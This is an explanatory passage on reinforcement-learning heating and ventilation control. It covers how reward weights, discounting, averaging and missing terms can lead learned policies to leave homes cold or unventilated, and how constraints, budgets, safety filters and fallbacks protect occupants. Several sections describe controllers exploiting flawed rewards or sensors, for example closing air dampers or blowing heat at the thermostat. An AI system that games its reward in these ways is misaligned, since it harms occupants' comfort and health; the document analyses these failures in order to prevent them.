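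A random generator produces buildings with two to four floors, varying their outline, room layout, occupancy, air-handling equipment and six properties of the walls and other outer surfaces. In a new building, a policy receives the floor plan, the timetable, a list of the sensors and settings, and a table showing which air-handling unit serves which zone. The listed inputs do not include the surface properties, so a policy would have to infer from the temperatures how quickly the building responds.

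Inferring this can lower a policy's score because the contest has no practice period. Every five-minute step counts towards the score, and two days of experimenting at the start take up about 7% of the test. Planning with a model is allowed, but a run may take at most ten times as long as one with the simplest on-off baseline, which rules out the slowest planners.

The score averages a mix of comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions over all 30 runs. None of the four hand-written controllers supplied for comparison is best everywhere, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as confirmation that transfer is difficult. It also means an entry should be compared with the best of the four in each run, since a controller that only switches between two sets of rules according to the weather might beat any single one of them on average.

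The contest tests a realistic form of transfer, with new floor plans and climates at the same time, but the training and test buildings come from the same generator and range of values. All of them have one hot-water system, sensors that work and a correct table of zones. A policy could win and still fail in an office where someone has swapped two sensor labels. The organisers plan live trials at four sites after the contest, which would test some of this.

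The first round closes on 13 November 2026 and the final round on 15 January 2027, so there are no results as of early October 2026.

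## How does a reward for saving energy come to sacrifice comfort?

A policy can learn quickly, transfer well and still leave people cold, because a cold house may be what its reward scores highest. In most studies the reward has the form

r = −E − w D,

where E is the electricity used in a step, in kilowatt-hours, D is the comfort violation in kelvin-hours, and w is a weight that converts one into the other. A weight of 0.08 kWh per K h means that avoiding one kelvin-hour of cold is worth 0.08 kWh of electricity.

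Some designers multiply the energy term by the electricity price or rescale both terms first, but the weight has the same role. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the ratio of the two weights selects a point on the trade-off between energy and comfort. The comfort term is often linear, which *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) calls a standard choice. In that paper, each of eight zones adds a penalty proportional to how far it is below 20 °C or above 26 °C.

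### The price of one degree

Holding the one-zone house at temperature T takes UA (T − T_out) of heat, so the heat pump draws UA (T − T_out)/COP of electricity. Keeping the house one degree warmer for an hour therefore costs

UA/COP = 0.2/3 = 0.067 kWh.

If the house is below its 20 °C limit, that degree also removes 1 K h of violation, which is worth w. Every degree up to 20 °C is worth its electricity if w is above 0.067, and none is if w is below that. There is no compromise temperature, because each degree uses the same amount of electricity and removes the same amount of violation.

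A real heat pump is less efficient in cold weather. At a COP of 2, each degree of heating takes 0.1 kWh an hour, which outweighs the penalty of w = 0.08 for leaving the house a degree too cold. The best policy under this reward therefore heats the house in mild weather and switches the heating off in the cold. At 5 °C outdoors and a COP of 3, holding 20 °C uses 1.0 kWh an hour, while an unheated house would end up 15 K too cold, for a penalty of 1.2. At −5 °C and a COP of 2, holding 20 °C uses 2.5 kWh an hour, but an unheated house would end up 25 K too cold, for a penalty of only 2.0.

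The house takes days to cool that far, but the same threshold applies from the first hour. One kilowatt-hour of heat warms the house by 0.1 K, and this warming decays with a time constant of 50 hours. As long as the house stays below its limit, that heat therefore removes 0.1 × 50 = 5 K h of violation in total. Supplying it takes a third of a kilowatt-hour of electricity at a COP of 3, which is again 0.067 kWh per K h.

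Poor insulation raises the threshold just as cold weather does. If UA is 0.25 instead of 0.2 kW/K, each degree of heating takes 0.083 kWh an hour even at a COP of 3, so a controller with a weight of 0.08 earns more reward by not heating at all. If a landlord used the same weight for every home, the worst-insulated homes would be the first to lose heating.

A squared penalty fails less dramatically. If the penalty is w (20 − T)², the first tenth of a degree of cold costs almost nothing, so the best policy always gives up a little warmth to save energy. It stops where the next bit of cold costs as much as it saves, at a shortfall of

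δ = UA / (2 w COP).

With w = 0.08 (now in kWh per K² h) and a COP of 3, the house stays 0.42 K below its limit permanently.

| House and heat pump | Cost of one degree for an hour | Best steady temperature, linear penalty | Best steady temperature, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original house, COP 3 | 0.067 kWh | 20.0 °C | 19.6 °C |
| Original house, COP 2 | 0.100 kWh | Heating off | 19.4 °C |
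| Leakier house, COP 3 | 0.083 kWh | Heating off | 19.5 °C |
| Leakier house, COP 2 | 0.125 kWh | Heating off | 19.2 °C |

Occupants can correct a steady half-degree offset by raising the setpoint, but this has no effect when the heating is off, because the threshold does not depend on the setpoint.

### Short-sighted learners need a larger weight

The discount factor raises the threshold further. Electricity counts in full when the heat pump uses it, but the warmth arrives over the following days, when rewards count for less. One kilowatt-hour of heat removes 5 K h of discomfort, but with γ = 0.99 and 15-minute steps this counts as 1.7 K h. At a COP of 3, the threshold triples from 0.067 to 0.2 kWh per K h. With γ = 0.999, it rises only to 0.08 kWh per K h.

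Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found a much stronger discount that had gone unnoticed in the Smart Buildings simulator. For each five-minute step into the future, the simulator multiplied a reward by 0.9 and the learning software multiplied it again by 0.99. The combined factor of 0.891 gave the learner a horizon of about 46 minutes. In the one-zone house, the same discount would raise the threshold to about 4.7 kWh per K h, 70 times its undiscounted value.

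In Li and Zhang's test, correcting the discount factor hardly changed energy costs under the original reward weights. But when the weight on comfort was doubled, the corrected learner began to preheat aggressively, and costs rose by 3.6%. A weight that works with one discount factor may therefore be wrong with another, even in the same building.

### Twelve weights in one house

The clearest measurements come from Liebeskind and colleagues, who trained SAC and DDPG, and ran MPC, on the BOPTEST house in Brussels at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. They expressed energy relative to a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day. For this 192 m² house, a weight of 1 therefore equals 4 kWh per K h, and the range runs from 0.08 to 8 kWh per K h.

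At the lowest comfort weights, not heating at all gave the best score. An unheated house accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours (K h) of comfort violation in 14 days, an average of about 7 K outside the comfort band. The ordinary PI controller accumulated 59 K h, half of it within two hours of a change in the band, because it did not heat in advance.

| Controller | Electricity, kWh/m² in 14 days | Violation, K h in 14 days |
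|---|---|---|
| No heating | 0 | 2,390 |
| PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

MPC started to heat at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11 (0.28 to 0.43 kWh per K h), several times the threshold in the one-zone house. A larger house probably loses more heat per degree, and this one has a fan and pump that draw another 531 W whenever the heat pump runs. MPC also plans only 24 hours ahead and ignores any warmth that remains afterwards, which has much the same effect as a low discount factor. The two learners started to heat at lower weights.

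The same reward produced good results when the weight was large enough. At a weight of 2, all three controllers used about 15% less electricity than the PI controller and had less than a quarter of its comfort violation. The failure at low weights is therefore not evidence against learned control itself, and MPC failed in the same way.

However, raising SAC's comfort weight from 2 to 100 removed another 9 K h of violations but increased electricity use by 47%, to well above that of the PI controller. Unlike in the one-zone model, the electricity needed to remove one kelvin-hour of violations rose with the weight, from between about 0.08 and 0.6 kWh at weights from 0.05 to 0.4, to up to 6.5 kWh at weights approaching 2. The last violations are probably the hardest to remove because they follow sudden changes in the comfort band, which a heated floor can meet only by starting hours earlier.

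Energy use varied most between weights of 0.05 and 0.4. Liebeskind and colleagues argue that a published weight means little unless readers know where it lies relative to this range. The study covers one house in one climate, so the range won't apply to other buildings.

### The same weight in two offices

Taboga and colleagues tried to make one weight work in thousands of buildings. Their reward is

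r = −(mean squared deviation from the target temperature) − w_E E/τ_E,

where τ_E is the average energy that their reactive controller uses in that type of building and climate zone. In the one-zone house, this is a sensible correction. A leakier house uses more energy under any controller, so if τ_E came from that same house, UA would cancel out of the threshold. But all buildings of one type and climate zone share a value, so a leaky building among well-insulated ones still has a costlier degree.

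The team trained PPO with the energy weight w_E set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in a small office and a medium one. Total energy use fell as the weight rose. The typical temperature deviation barely changed in the medium office, but in the small office the policy switched the HVAC system off at high weights.

The reward alone may not explain why PPO left the small office unheated. At a weight of 5, running the plant at its usual level incurs a penalty of 5 per step, the same as a temperature deviation of √5 ≈ 2.2 K. Switching the plant off therefore scores better than good control only if the root-mean-square deviation from the target stays below about 2.2 K, and an unheated office in a cold winter would drift much further. PPO discounted rewards by 2% every five minutes, so it may have given too little weight to the later benefit of heating, or it may have settled on a poor policy for other reasons.

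Taboga and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 for the benchmark because it led to no such policies in any of their test buildings, in winter or summer. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but they found it by trying weights until the bad behaviour disappeared.

Most designers in the field choose these weights by trial and error. Togashi (2025), in *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control*, reviewed 79 studies and, according to Liebeskind and colleagues, found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. Trial and error can find a good weight for one simulated building, but it gives little evidence of what would work in another building or a colder winter. An installer can't repeat the process in an occupied house, because each bad guess would leave the occupants cold for a week.

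Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adjusted the weights as the outdoor temperature changed and tested this with SAC on two BOPTEST cases. In the one-zone house, such a rule could raise w in cold weather to keep it above UA/COP. The rule would still need a different setting for a leakier house, because the outdoor temperature doesn't depend on a building's insulation.

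### Rooms behind an average

Many rewards average the comfort violation over all zones, so one cold room lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose the one-zone house is instead divided into ten rooms that together lose 0.2 kW/K. An average room loses 0.02 kW/K, so keeping it one degree warmer takes 0.0067 kWh of electricity an hour at a COP of 3. With w = 0.08 and a mean over ten rooms, a kelvin-hour of violation in that room carries a penalty of 0.008, which is just enough to justify heating it.

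A corner room that loses 0.03 kW/K takes 0.01 kWh per degree to heat, so the best policy leaves it with only the warmth that comes through the walls. Even though the house as a whole passes the threshold, its coldest room does not. Summing the zones instead of averaging them makes each room count for more at the same weight, but the corner room is still the first to fail if the weight is too low.

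Averages over time also hide problems. TD3 achieved a better average reward in the data centre but had more temperature violations, a trade-off that Manjavacas and colleagues called "ultimately profitable for the agent".

### What the reward leaves out

Training doesn't teach a policy to protect anything the reward leaves out, and the most serious omission is fresh air. Suppose 0.05 of the one-zone house's 0.2 kW/K comes from ventilating it with 150 m³ of outdoor air an hour, a normal amount for five people. When it is 0 °C outdoors, a policy that can close the air damper would save 1 kW of heat, or about 8 kWh of electricity a day, without changing the room temperature. A reward based on energy and temperature will therefore favour closing the damper, whatever their relative weights. At a tenth of the normal airflow, five people would eventually push the carbon dioxide concentration above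 6,000 ppm, compared with the 900 ppm at which the ventilation rule described earlier opens its dampers fully.

Designers also leave comfort factors out of the reward because they can't measure them. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* uses temperature alone because its testbed has no sensors for humidity or air speed. Leaving out humidity matters most in hot, humid weather. A cooling coil removes moisture only while it is cold enough for water to condense on it, so a policy can save energy by running the coil warmer and blowing more air, which keeps the thermostat reading at 24 °C but leaves the room clammy.

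Few rewards account for wear on the equipment either. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) charged €0.0133 each time the compressor in the Brussels house started, based on a €2,000 compressor lasting 150,000 starts. The reward also subtracted the cost of electricity and €1 per kelvin-hour of violation. In the peak heating period, PPO started the compressor 4.3 times a day, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary controller. The charge came to only about six cents a day, so the frequent starts barely lowered PPO's reward.

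SAC avoided the penalty by never switching the compressor off. But under the formula, the compressor counted as running at anything above 0.1% of full output, and in milder weather SAC's command sometimes fell to about that level. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real compressor's minimum stable output is more like 10–20%. In a real house, the compressor would therefore sometimes have stopped and started, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

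Over the 14 days, SAC left 0.8 K h of comfort violation and PPO about 6.9 K h. Ahmed and colleagues attribute PPO's lower bill to underheating. They prefer SAC because they put comfort first and because avoiding starts protects the compressor. They add that SAC saves €0.20 on wear, which is more than the extra €0.10 its electricity costs compared with the ordinary controller. However, the electricity figures are almost certainly per square metre, since under 4 kWh could not heat a 192 m² house through two cold weeks. For the whole house, SAC's extra electricity would cost about €20.

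If the training reward covered the whole house, as its formula implies, PPO scored better on it than SAC. PPO's electricity cost about €73 less, and its additional 6 K h of comfort violation added only about €6 in penalties. PPO's house was hardly cold compared with the house under the ordinary controller, which left 8.4 K h of violation and used more electricity. Still, anyone who prefers SAC's result should change the reward as well as the algorithm.

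### When the measurements are wrong

Even a well-chosen comfort term can fail if its inputs do not reflect what people feel. In *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020), the comfort term scores how close the supply-air temperature is to the building's average preferred temperature, and does not include room temperature. If people prefer 21 °C, supply air at 21 °C scores best, but it cannot keep a room at 21 °C in winter, because the air has to be warmer than the room to replace the heat the room loses. Reheat coils in the terminal boxes can make up the difference, so the building need not be cold, but the reward would not reflect whether it was.

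A badly placed sensor causes a similar problem. If the thermostat reads 1 K too high, the policy can hold the house at 19 °C and save about 1.6 kWh a day without penalty, while the occupants experience 24 K h of violation. A learning policy could also exploit an error it controls. If a warm-air outlet blows towards the thermostat, short bursts of heat will raise the reading without warming the rest of the room. Independent sensors can reveal a gap between the thermostat reading and the room temperature, as in the Indiana house, where the thermostat relied on its own sensor.

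Wrong occupancy data can remove the comfort penalty while people are in the building. Jang and colleagues count discomfort only when the building is occupied and PPD is above 20%. The occupancy condition avoids heating empty rooms, but it depends on accurate data about when they are empty. Suppose the one-zone house is at 20 °C at 09:00, it is 0 °C outdoors, and the timetable lists the house as empty until 17:00. The best policy may leave the heating off, and the house will cool to 17 °C. Someone working from home would experience 12 K h of violation, but the reward would include no penalty for it. A motion sensor that misses people sitting still would have the same effect.

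Under the second condition, the policy incurs no penalty for leaving 19% of people dissatisfied. With a mandatory range like this, saving energy will tend to push the building towards the edge of the range. The designer should therefore set the limit where people are still comfortable, before complaints begin.

### A reward that makes energy cheaper during discomfort

The reward for the Madrid underfloor heating contains a less obvious risk. Manjavacas and colleagues used

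r = −ω λ_P P/√(1 + C̄) − (1 − ω) λ_C C̄,

where P is the heat pump's power, C̄ is the violation averaged over the zones, λ_P and λ_C are scaling factors, and ω is the weight on energy. The square root reduces the energy penalty while rooms are uncomfortable, so that the policy will spend more electricity to fix the problem. But it also means that discomfort makes the electricity already in use cheaper. Differentiating with respect to C̄, with power held constant, gives

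∂r/∂C̄ = ½ ω λ_P P (1 + C̄)^(−3/2) − (1 − ω) λ_C.

Making the rooms less comfortable can increase the reward even if it saves no energy. If the rooms start out perfectly comfortable, this happens when ω λ_P P is more than twice (1 − ω) λ_C.

The average results of the Stockholm pilot study fit scaling factors of about 0.001 per watt for power and 1 per kelvin for discomfort. With the pilot's ω of 0.5, the heat pump would have had to draw more than 2,000 W before the reward favored saving energy over comfort, and it averaged only 300–360 W. For Madrid, the team raised ω to 0.75 because preliminary tests showed lower energy use without a loss of comfort. If the scaling factors stayed the same, this threshold fell to about 670 W, which a heat pump in a large house could easily exceed on a cold day.

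In the one-zone house at 0 °C outdoors, the heat pump draws 1,333 W to hold 20 °C. With ω = 0.75 and no square root, keeping the house one degree cooler would reduce the energy penalty by 0.05 but add a comfort penalty of 0.25, so the best policy would hold 20 °C. With the square root, the best temperature is about 19.3 °C, where the energy penalty is 0.26 lower (0.74 instead of 1.00) and the comfort penalty is only 0.175.

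Averaging over zones adds to the problem. If one of seven rooms is 2 K too cold, C̄ is 0.29 K. The energy penalty falls by 0.12 and the comfort penalty rises by only 0.07, so the reward improves even though the heat pump still draws 1,333 W.

This analysis of the formula uses estimated scaling factors, and Manjavacas and colleagues did not observe the failure it describes. In simulation, their policy let one bedroom fall up to 2 K below its limit in the coldest months, when the heat pump works hardest, but an undersized heating circuit in that room could also explain this. Retraining the policy without the square root would show which explanation is right. Data from the 13 spring days in the real house can't, because the house needed little heating.

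### Making "all off" a losing strategy

The simulator behind the Smart Buildings Challenge once used a reward that could favor turning everything down. According to Li and Zhang, comfort had a weight of 0.2, while energy cost and carbon emissions had 0.4 each. The comfort term could not fall below −1, so discomfort could lower the reward by at most 0.2 per step, however cold the building became. If keeping people comfortable required more than a quarter of the maximum energy cost and emissions, a controller would score higher by abandoning comfort.

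Li and Zhang's test could not reveal this weakness because it covered a mild July day in Mountain View, California, when the weather kept the building comfortable even under a policy that neglected comfort. A fixed policy that held both setpoints at their lowest values had the lowest cost under the standard limits, $35.51 a day, and caused no comfort violations. The fans and pumps kept running because the policy could not switch them off.

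For the 2026 contest, Goldfeder and colleagues changed the reward to

r = 0.6 p − 0.2 c − 0.2 e,

where p is the comfort term, c the energy cost and e the carbon emissions. The comfort term is zero when every occupied zone is within its band. It falls linearly up to 5 K outside the band, then quadratically and without a lower limit. Abandoning a building to the cold therefore costs more with every degree, while the energy saving from each degree stays roughly constant.

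A penalty that gets steeper as the house gets colder still protects comfort only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the one-zone house has a linear penalty of 0.08 kWh per K h up to 5 K, and that beyond 5 K the penalty for each further degree rises in proportion to the shortfall. At a COP of 2, keeping the house one degree warmer takes 0.1 kWh an hour, so the best policy would let the house cool until it was 6.25 K too cold and then heat it to hold it there. The quadratic part of the penalty stops the controller from leaving the heating off entirely, but the resulting 13.75 °C is too cold for a living room. The contest's larger weight on comfort should keep zones near the band.

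The contest also sums discomfort across zones, weighted by the number of people in each, so one badly heated meeting room can dominate the total for a whole run. This largely removes the incentive to sacrifice comfort in a difficult room if many people use it, but someone working alone in a corner office still counts for little compared with a full meeting room.

The organisers include an "all off" policy for comparison with their four hand-written controllers. Entrants can use it to check how much the reward penalises doing nothing in each training building and climate. The same check would be worth adding to any study of learned HVAC control, since it takes one simulation run and no training.

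The simulator handles fresh air separately, through ventilation minimums. Besides the damper and recirculation limits described earlier, a running air-handling unit must maintain a minimum duct pressure, so a policy can't save energy by closing every damper while the fans run. But the policy can switch the units off, and the comfort term measures only temperature. In mild weather, an occupied office could stay within its temperature band with the fans off, so the policy's score would improve even though people got no fresh air. A rule outside the reward that keeps the fans on whenever people are present would prevent this.

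## Can constraints and safeguards protect occupants better than a weighted reward?

A weighted reward lets a policy give up any amount of comfort if that saves enough electricity. People can reasonably disagree about whether half a degree is worth the money, but a policy should not be free to trade away limits that protect health or equipment. Designers can write such limits into the learning problem as constraints, or enforce them outside the learned policy, where training cannot weaken them.

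### Limits that are not a matter of taste

The World Health Organization's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (WHO, 2018) strongly recommend keeping homes warm enough to protect health, and give 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons. The evidence does not show exactly where harm begins, and older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need warmer homes. An earlier WHO working group found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people at indoor temperatures of 18 to 24 °C.

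Comfort bands in this literature usually start above the health minimum. In the Brussels house, the lower limit was between 19.5 and 22 °C while people were at home, so a room at 21 °C could count as a violation without endangering anyone. A kelvin-hour of violation at 21 °C can score the same as one at 15 °C, which is a good reason to treat the health minimum as a separate limit instead of raising the weight on the whole band.

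Other limits do not appear in the room temperature at all:

| Limit | Typical requirement | Why saving energy works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh air | For offices, 2.5 litres a second per person plus 0.3 per square metre (ASHRAE Standard 62.1) | Outdoor air needs heating or cooling |
| Hot-water hygiene | Storage at about 60 °C, because *Legionella* bacteria multiply between roughly 20 and 45 °C | A heat pump is more efficient at 45 °C, which is hot enough for a shower |
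| Damp | Relative humidity below about 80% at wall surfaces, to prevent mould | Cooler walls and less ventilation raise it |
| Frost | A minimum of about 5 °C in an empty building | An empty building has no comfort penalty |
| Compressor wear | Minimum running and resting times | Frequent switching costs little electricity |

Air at 20 °C and 50% relative humidity reaches about 83% where it cools to 12 °C against a wall, so mould can grow in a cold room even when nobody is using it. Frost takes longer to become a risk, but when it is −5 °C outdoors, the unheated one-zone house cools from 20 to 5 °C in about 46 hours, which is less than a long weekend.

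Requiring a compressor to stay on for at least ten minutes and off for at least ten minutes prevents rapid cycling but still allows 72 starts a day. The PPO policy that Ahmed and colleagues trained made 4.3 starts a day in the peak heating period, all of which this rule would have allowed. A daily limit on starts, or a larger reward penalty for each one, would address the gradual wear that starts cause.

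### From a weight to a constraint

The constrained formulation minimises energy subject to a limit on violation, instead of adding the two together. In its strictest form, the violation c must be zero at every step. Learning algorithms usually work with a weaker version, in which the policy maximises the return J_r from energy alone, subject to

J_c = E[ Σ γ_c^k c_k ] ≤ d.

Here J_c is the expected discounted violation, γ_c is its discount factor and d is the amount the designer allows. A Lagrangian method turns this back into a single score,

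J_r − λ (J_c − d),

where the multiplier λ acts as the comfort weight but changes during training. Liebeskind and colleagues trained their constrained learners by repeating four steps:

1. The policy runs in the simulator, which records energy and violation separately.
2. A second critic learns to estimate the expected violation, Ĵ_c.
3. The actor changes to improve the score at the current λ.
4. The multiplier moves to λ + η (Ĵ_c − d), where η is its learning rate, but stays between zero and a ceiling λ_max.

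If the estimated violation is above d, λ rises and the next policy puts more weight on comfort. If it is below d, λ falls and the next policy saves more energy.

Suppose λ starts at zero in the one-zone house, and d allows a little discomfort. At first, the best policy is to leave the heating off. The violation exceeds d, so λ rises until it passes 0.067 kWh per K h, where heating becomes worthwhile. In the leakier house, λ would keep rising to 0.083. The method therefore finds each building's threshold, which a designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

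However, it finds the threshold only for the building the policy trains in. λ stays fixed after training, so if the simulated house is better insulated than the real one, the policy can meet its limit in training but violate it in the real house.

### What the hard formulation cost

Liebeskind and colleagues compared the two formulations on the BOPTEST house in Brussels. The table gives electricity use and comfort violation over 14 days. The largest weight in their main sweep was 2.

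| Method | Weighted, weight 2 | Hard formulation | Weighted, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 kWh/m², 6.5 K h | 2.30 kWh/m², 4.3 K h | – |
| SAC | 2.11 kWh/m², 13.1 K h | 2.81 kWh/m², 7.5 K h | 3.10 kWh/m², 3.8 K h |
| DDPG | 2.13 kWh/m², 14.3 K h | 2.76 kWh/m², 12.7 K h | 2.83 kWh/m², 5.2 K h |

Compared with a weight of 2, the hard formulation raised MPC's energy use by 7% and reduced its comfort violation by 33%. SAC used 33% more energy, with 43% less violation, and DDPG used 30% more, with 11% less. DDPG's reduction in violation is well within the variation between its five training runs, so it may be due to chance.

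Removing each of the last few kelvin-hours took about 13 kWh of electricity for the whole house with MPC, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG. Hard-constrained MPC still used 8% less electricity than the ordinary PI controller, but the hard-constrained learners used 11–13% more, so they no longer saved any energy. Most of the electricity used to remove those kelvin-hours probably did little for anyone's health, because the band was far above 18 °C while people were at home.

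### Why the multiplier hit its ceiling

The large difference for the learners depends partly on the team's decision to set d to zero, which meant that the update always added the estimated violation to λ. Some violation was unavoidable because an episode could start with the house outside its band, and the heat pump could not cool an overheated house. These violations pushed the multiplier up, and nothing in the update could lower it.

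In all ten training runs, five for each algorithm, λ ended at its ceiling of 100. For this house, that means using up to 400 kWh to avoid one kelvin-hour. λ probably reached the ceiling early in training. With SAC's chosen learning rate and the violation estimates from the end of training, it would climb from zero to 100 in about 6,000–8,000 updates, which is less than 1% of the training if λ changed with every network update.

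For most of the training, the "hard" learners were therefore ordinary weighted learners with a weight of 100. A lower ceiling on that weight would probably have reduced both the extra energy use and the protection. MPC used a weight of 1,000, but its result depended less on the value. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 changed its energy use by only 0.7%. Above a certain threshold, a linear penalty gives the same plan as a strict limit whenever a plan without violations exists.

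SAC and DDPG violated the temperature band less when they trained with a fixed weight of 100 than when λ rose to 100. The way training parameters were chosen may explain some of this. For the constrained learners, the search minimized energy use among candidates that violated the band no more than the PI controller did, whereas for the weighted learners it counted every kelvin-hour of violation at full weight.

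### Why hard limits still fail

None of the hard-constrained controllers stayed inside the band all the time, and no change to the formulation could have achieved that. The one-zone house has the same problem in very cold weather. Its 6 kW heat pump can keep it at most 30 K warmer than the outdoor air, so at −12 °C the house settles at 18 °C even at full power and cannot meet a 20 °C limit. Some violation is also unavoidable if the house has already cooled to 17 °C when the 20 °C limit starts at 07:00.

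A limit on expected violation also does not restrict the violation on any particular night. Suppose the designer allows an average of 0.4 K h a night. Over 100 nights, the policy could keep the house comfortable on 99 and still meet the limit with all 40 K h of violation on the remaining night, which would leave the house at 15 °C for eight hours.

To save energy, the policy would also use up its allowance in the coldest weather and in the leakiest homes, because a kelvin-hour of cold saves the most electricity under those conditions. A low comfort weight creates the same incentive.

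Mulayim and colleagues limited average discomfort in the occupied Indiana house. Every 12 hours, their MPC searched for the lowest discomfort weight that it predicted would keep average PPD below 10%, then adjusted that weight by hand-tuned factors for day and night. The average PPD was 9.9%, but the worst value was 24.7%.

### A budget in kelvin-hours

A positive d would let the multiplier settle, but it would also permit some violation, and someone would have to choose how much. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set this amount directly as an average violation per step. Their MPC adjusts the comfort band while it runs the building, so the limit does not depend on training.

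After every 15-minute step, the controller updates a running account,

η(t) = η(t−1) + K (α − v(t)),

where α is the budget in K h per step, v(t) is the violation it has just measured, and K is a gain of 0.25. A surplus widens the comfort band, up to a cap. When the account has little surplus or is overspent, the controller narrows the band by a safety margin based on earlier prediction errors. A budget of 0.02 K h per step, for example, allows an average violation of 0.08 K. One day without any violation earns enough credit to widen the band by 1.9 K, less the safety margin, but in the simulations the cap stopped it at 1 K.

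Shi and Jones tested this in the simulated Brussels house, with 20 runs at each setting. Budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 produced average violations of 0.0198 and 0.0496. The results were almost the same with three other building models. With the noisiest sensors and worst forecasts, the average violation under the 0.05 budget was only 0.043, because the cap kept the controller from using the full budget.

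The controller used about a third less energy than the default one. Much of this saving probably came from the hours when the family was out, because the default controller kept the house at about 20.5 °C while the comfort band allowed 16 °C. Tightening the budget from 0.05 to 0.005 had a much smaller effect, raising energy use by only about 6%. At 0.005, the house had 36% less violation than under the default controller, but at 0.02 it had nearly three times as much.

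Shi and Jones then ran the controller in an occupied Swiss house for three six-day periods in spring 2026. With violation budgets of 0.015 and 0.030, violations averaged 0.0145 and 0.0278. In the third run, with a budget of 0.050, they averaged only 0.0284 because the weather was mild. The residents' usual controller had averaged 0.0020 in February, so the new one allowed more violation than they were used to. The weather differed too much between runs for a fair energy comparison.

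This method controls the average more reliably than a weight does, but it does not protect occupants on a particular night. Unused budget accumulates as credit without limit, so a month without violations at a budget of 0.02 builds up 58 K h. The controller could then let the house stay 1 K too cold for about two and a half days. Hours when nobody is home also build up credit, which the controller can use after people return. On any one night, the occupants' main protection is therefore the cap on how far the band can widen.

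Giving each room its own violation budget can at least stop one room from using another's. In a simulated two-room flat in Milan, Shi and Jones set budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, and the average violations were 0.0194 and 0.0491, even though the rooms shared a heat pump. They tested only MPC, but a learned policy that takes the comfort limits as inputs could also follow an adjustable band.

### Checking each action before the equipment receives it

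In *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that penalty-based methods are hard to tune and can lead to "catastrophic constraint violations". An action filter, or safety layer, does not rely on penalties because it checks every command after the policy chooses it.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a filter of this kind for learned controllers in general. The filter uses a model to predict the result of each proposed action, then looks for a backup plan that would keep the system within its limits from there. The policy is free to explore any action for which the filter finds such a plan, and the filter changes any other action.

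Suppose the filter has to keep the one-zone house above 18 °C, and the forecast is for ten hours at −15 °C. The house will cool even with the heating at full power, so it must be at 18.7 °C or warmer when the cold begins. A filter with a correct model will start heating early enough, even if the policy would not. A rule that turns on the heating at 18 °C would act too late.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the filter uses a heat loss coefficient of 0.16 kW/K when the true value is 0.2, it will calculate that the heat pump can keep up with the heat loss and let the house start the night at 18.0 °C. The temperature will then fall to 17.5 °C by morning. Wabersich and Zeilinger include uncertainty in the model, which helps if the real error is within the assumed range. A wider range makes the filter safer but causes it to overrule the policy more often. The filter also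 needs working sensors, an adequate forecast and equipment that carries out its commands.

A filter protects only the quantity it checks. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, built one to make a building meet requests from the electricity grid operator, such as using 30% less energy than usual between certain hours. The filter divides the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time, adds a tolerance that grows when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and uses the result as an upper limit on the heating valve. It only tracks energy use, so it needs no building model. But once the room has used its allowance, the formula keeps the valve closed however cold the room gets.

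Jüni and colleagues report that the filter ensured full compliance with the operator's requests in a simulated bedroom. Over a month, the room had 103.6 K h of comfort violation with the filter and 100.6 K h without it, compared with 97.1 K h under an on/off thermostat and 75.6 K h under a learned policy that ignored the operator. The filtered policy was therefore less comfortable than the thermostat over the month, although it had been 45.5% more comfortable in a three-day test. The comfort band was 23.5–25 °C, so these violations need not have been a health risk. Jüni and colleagues still suggest that such requests may be unsuitable in extreme weather.

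Another approach is to check the whole policy once, after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does this with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as its inputs change. With this limit, the analysis can cover a range of inputs without testing every one. It aims to prove that temperatures that start within a safe range stay there.

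The PPO policy passed this check with a margin of 2.003 °C, but the study's 27.6% energy saving came from a SAC policy that was not checked this way. The proof also depends on how well the model represents the house, and any further learning would change the policy that the proof covers.

### Fixed limits and fallback controls

A fixed limit in the building's own controls is much simpler. For the trial in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues barred setpoints below 17 °C, which is still 1 K below the WHO figure. A setpoint limit also protects occupants only if the thermostat reads correctly and the heating has enough power.

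A limit enforced in the boiler or thermostat keeps working when the internet connection fails, unlike one enforced in cloud software. Fixed minimums also need to prevent every way of bypassing them. The ventilation rules of Goldfeder and colleagues did not, because they still let a policy switch the fans off.

A fallback hands control to the conventional controller when something goes wrong. It should respond to missing sensor data and missed commands as well as low temperatures. Otherwise, a thermostat that loses its connection overnight may keep the night setpoint all the next day. Once the fallback takes over, the building should perform about as well as it would if the conventional controller had started from the state the policy left it in.

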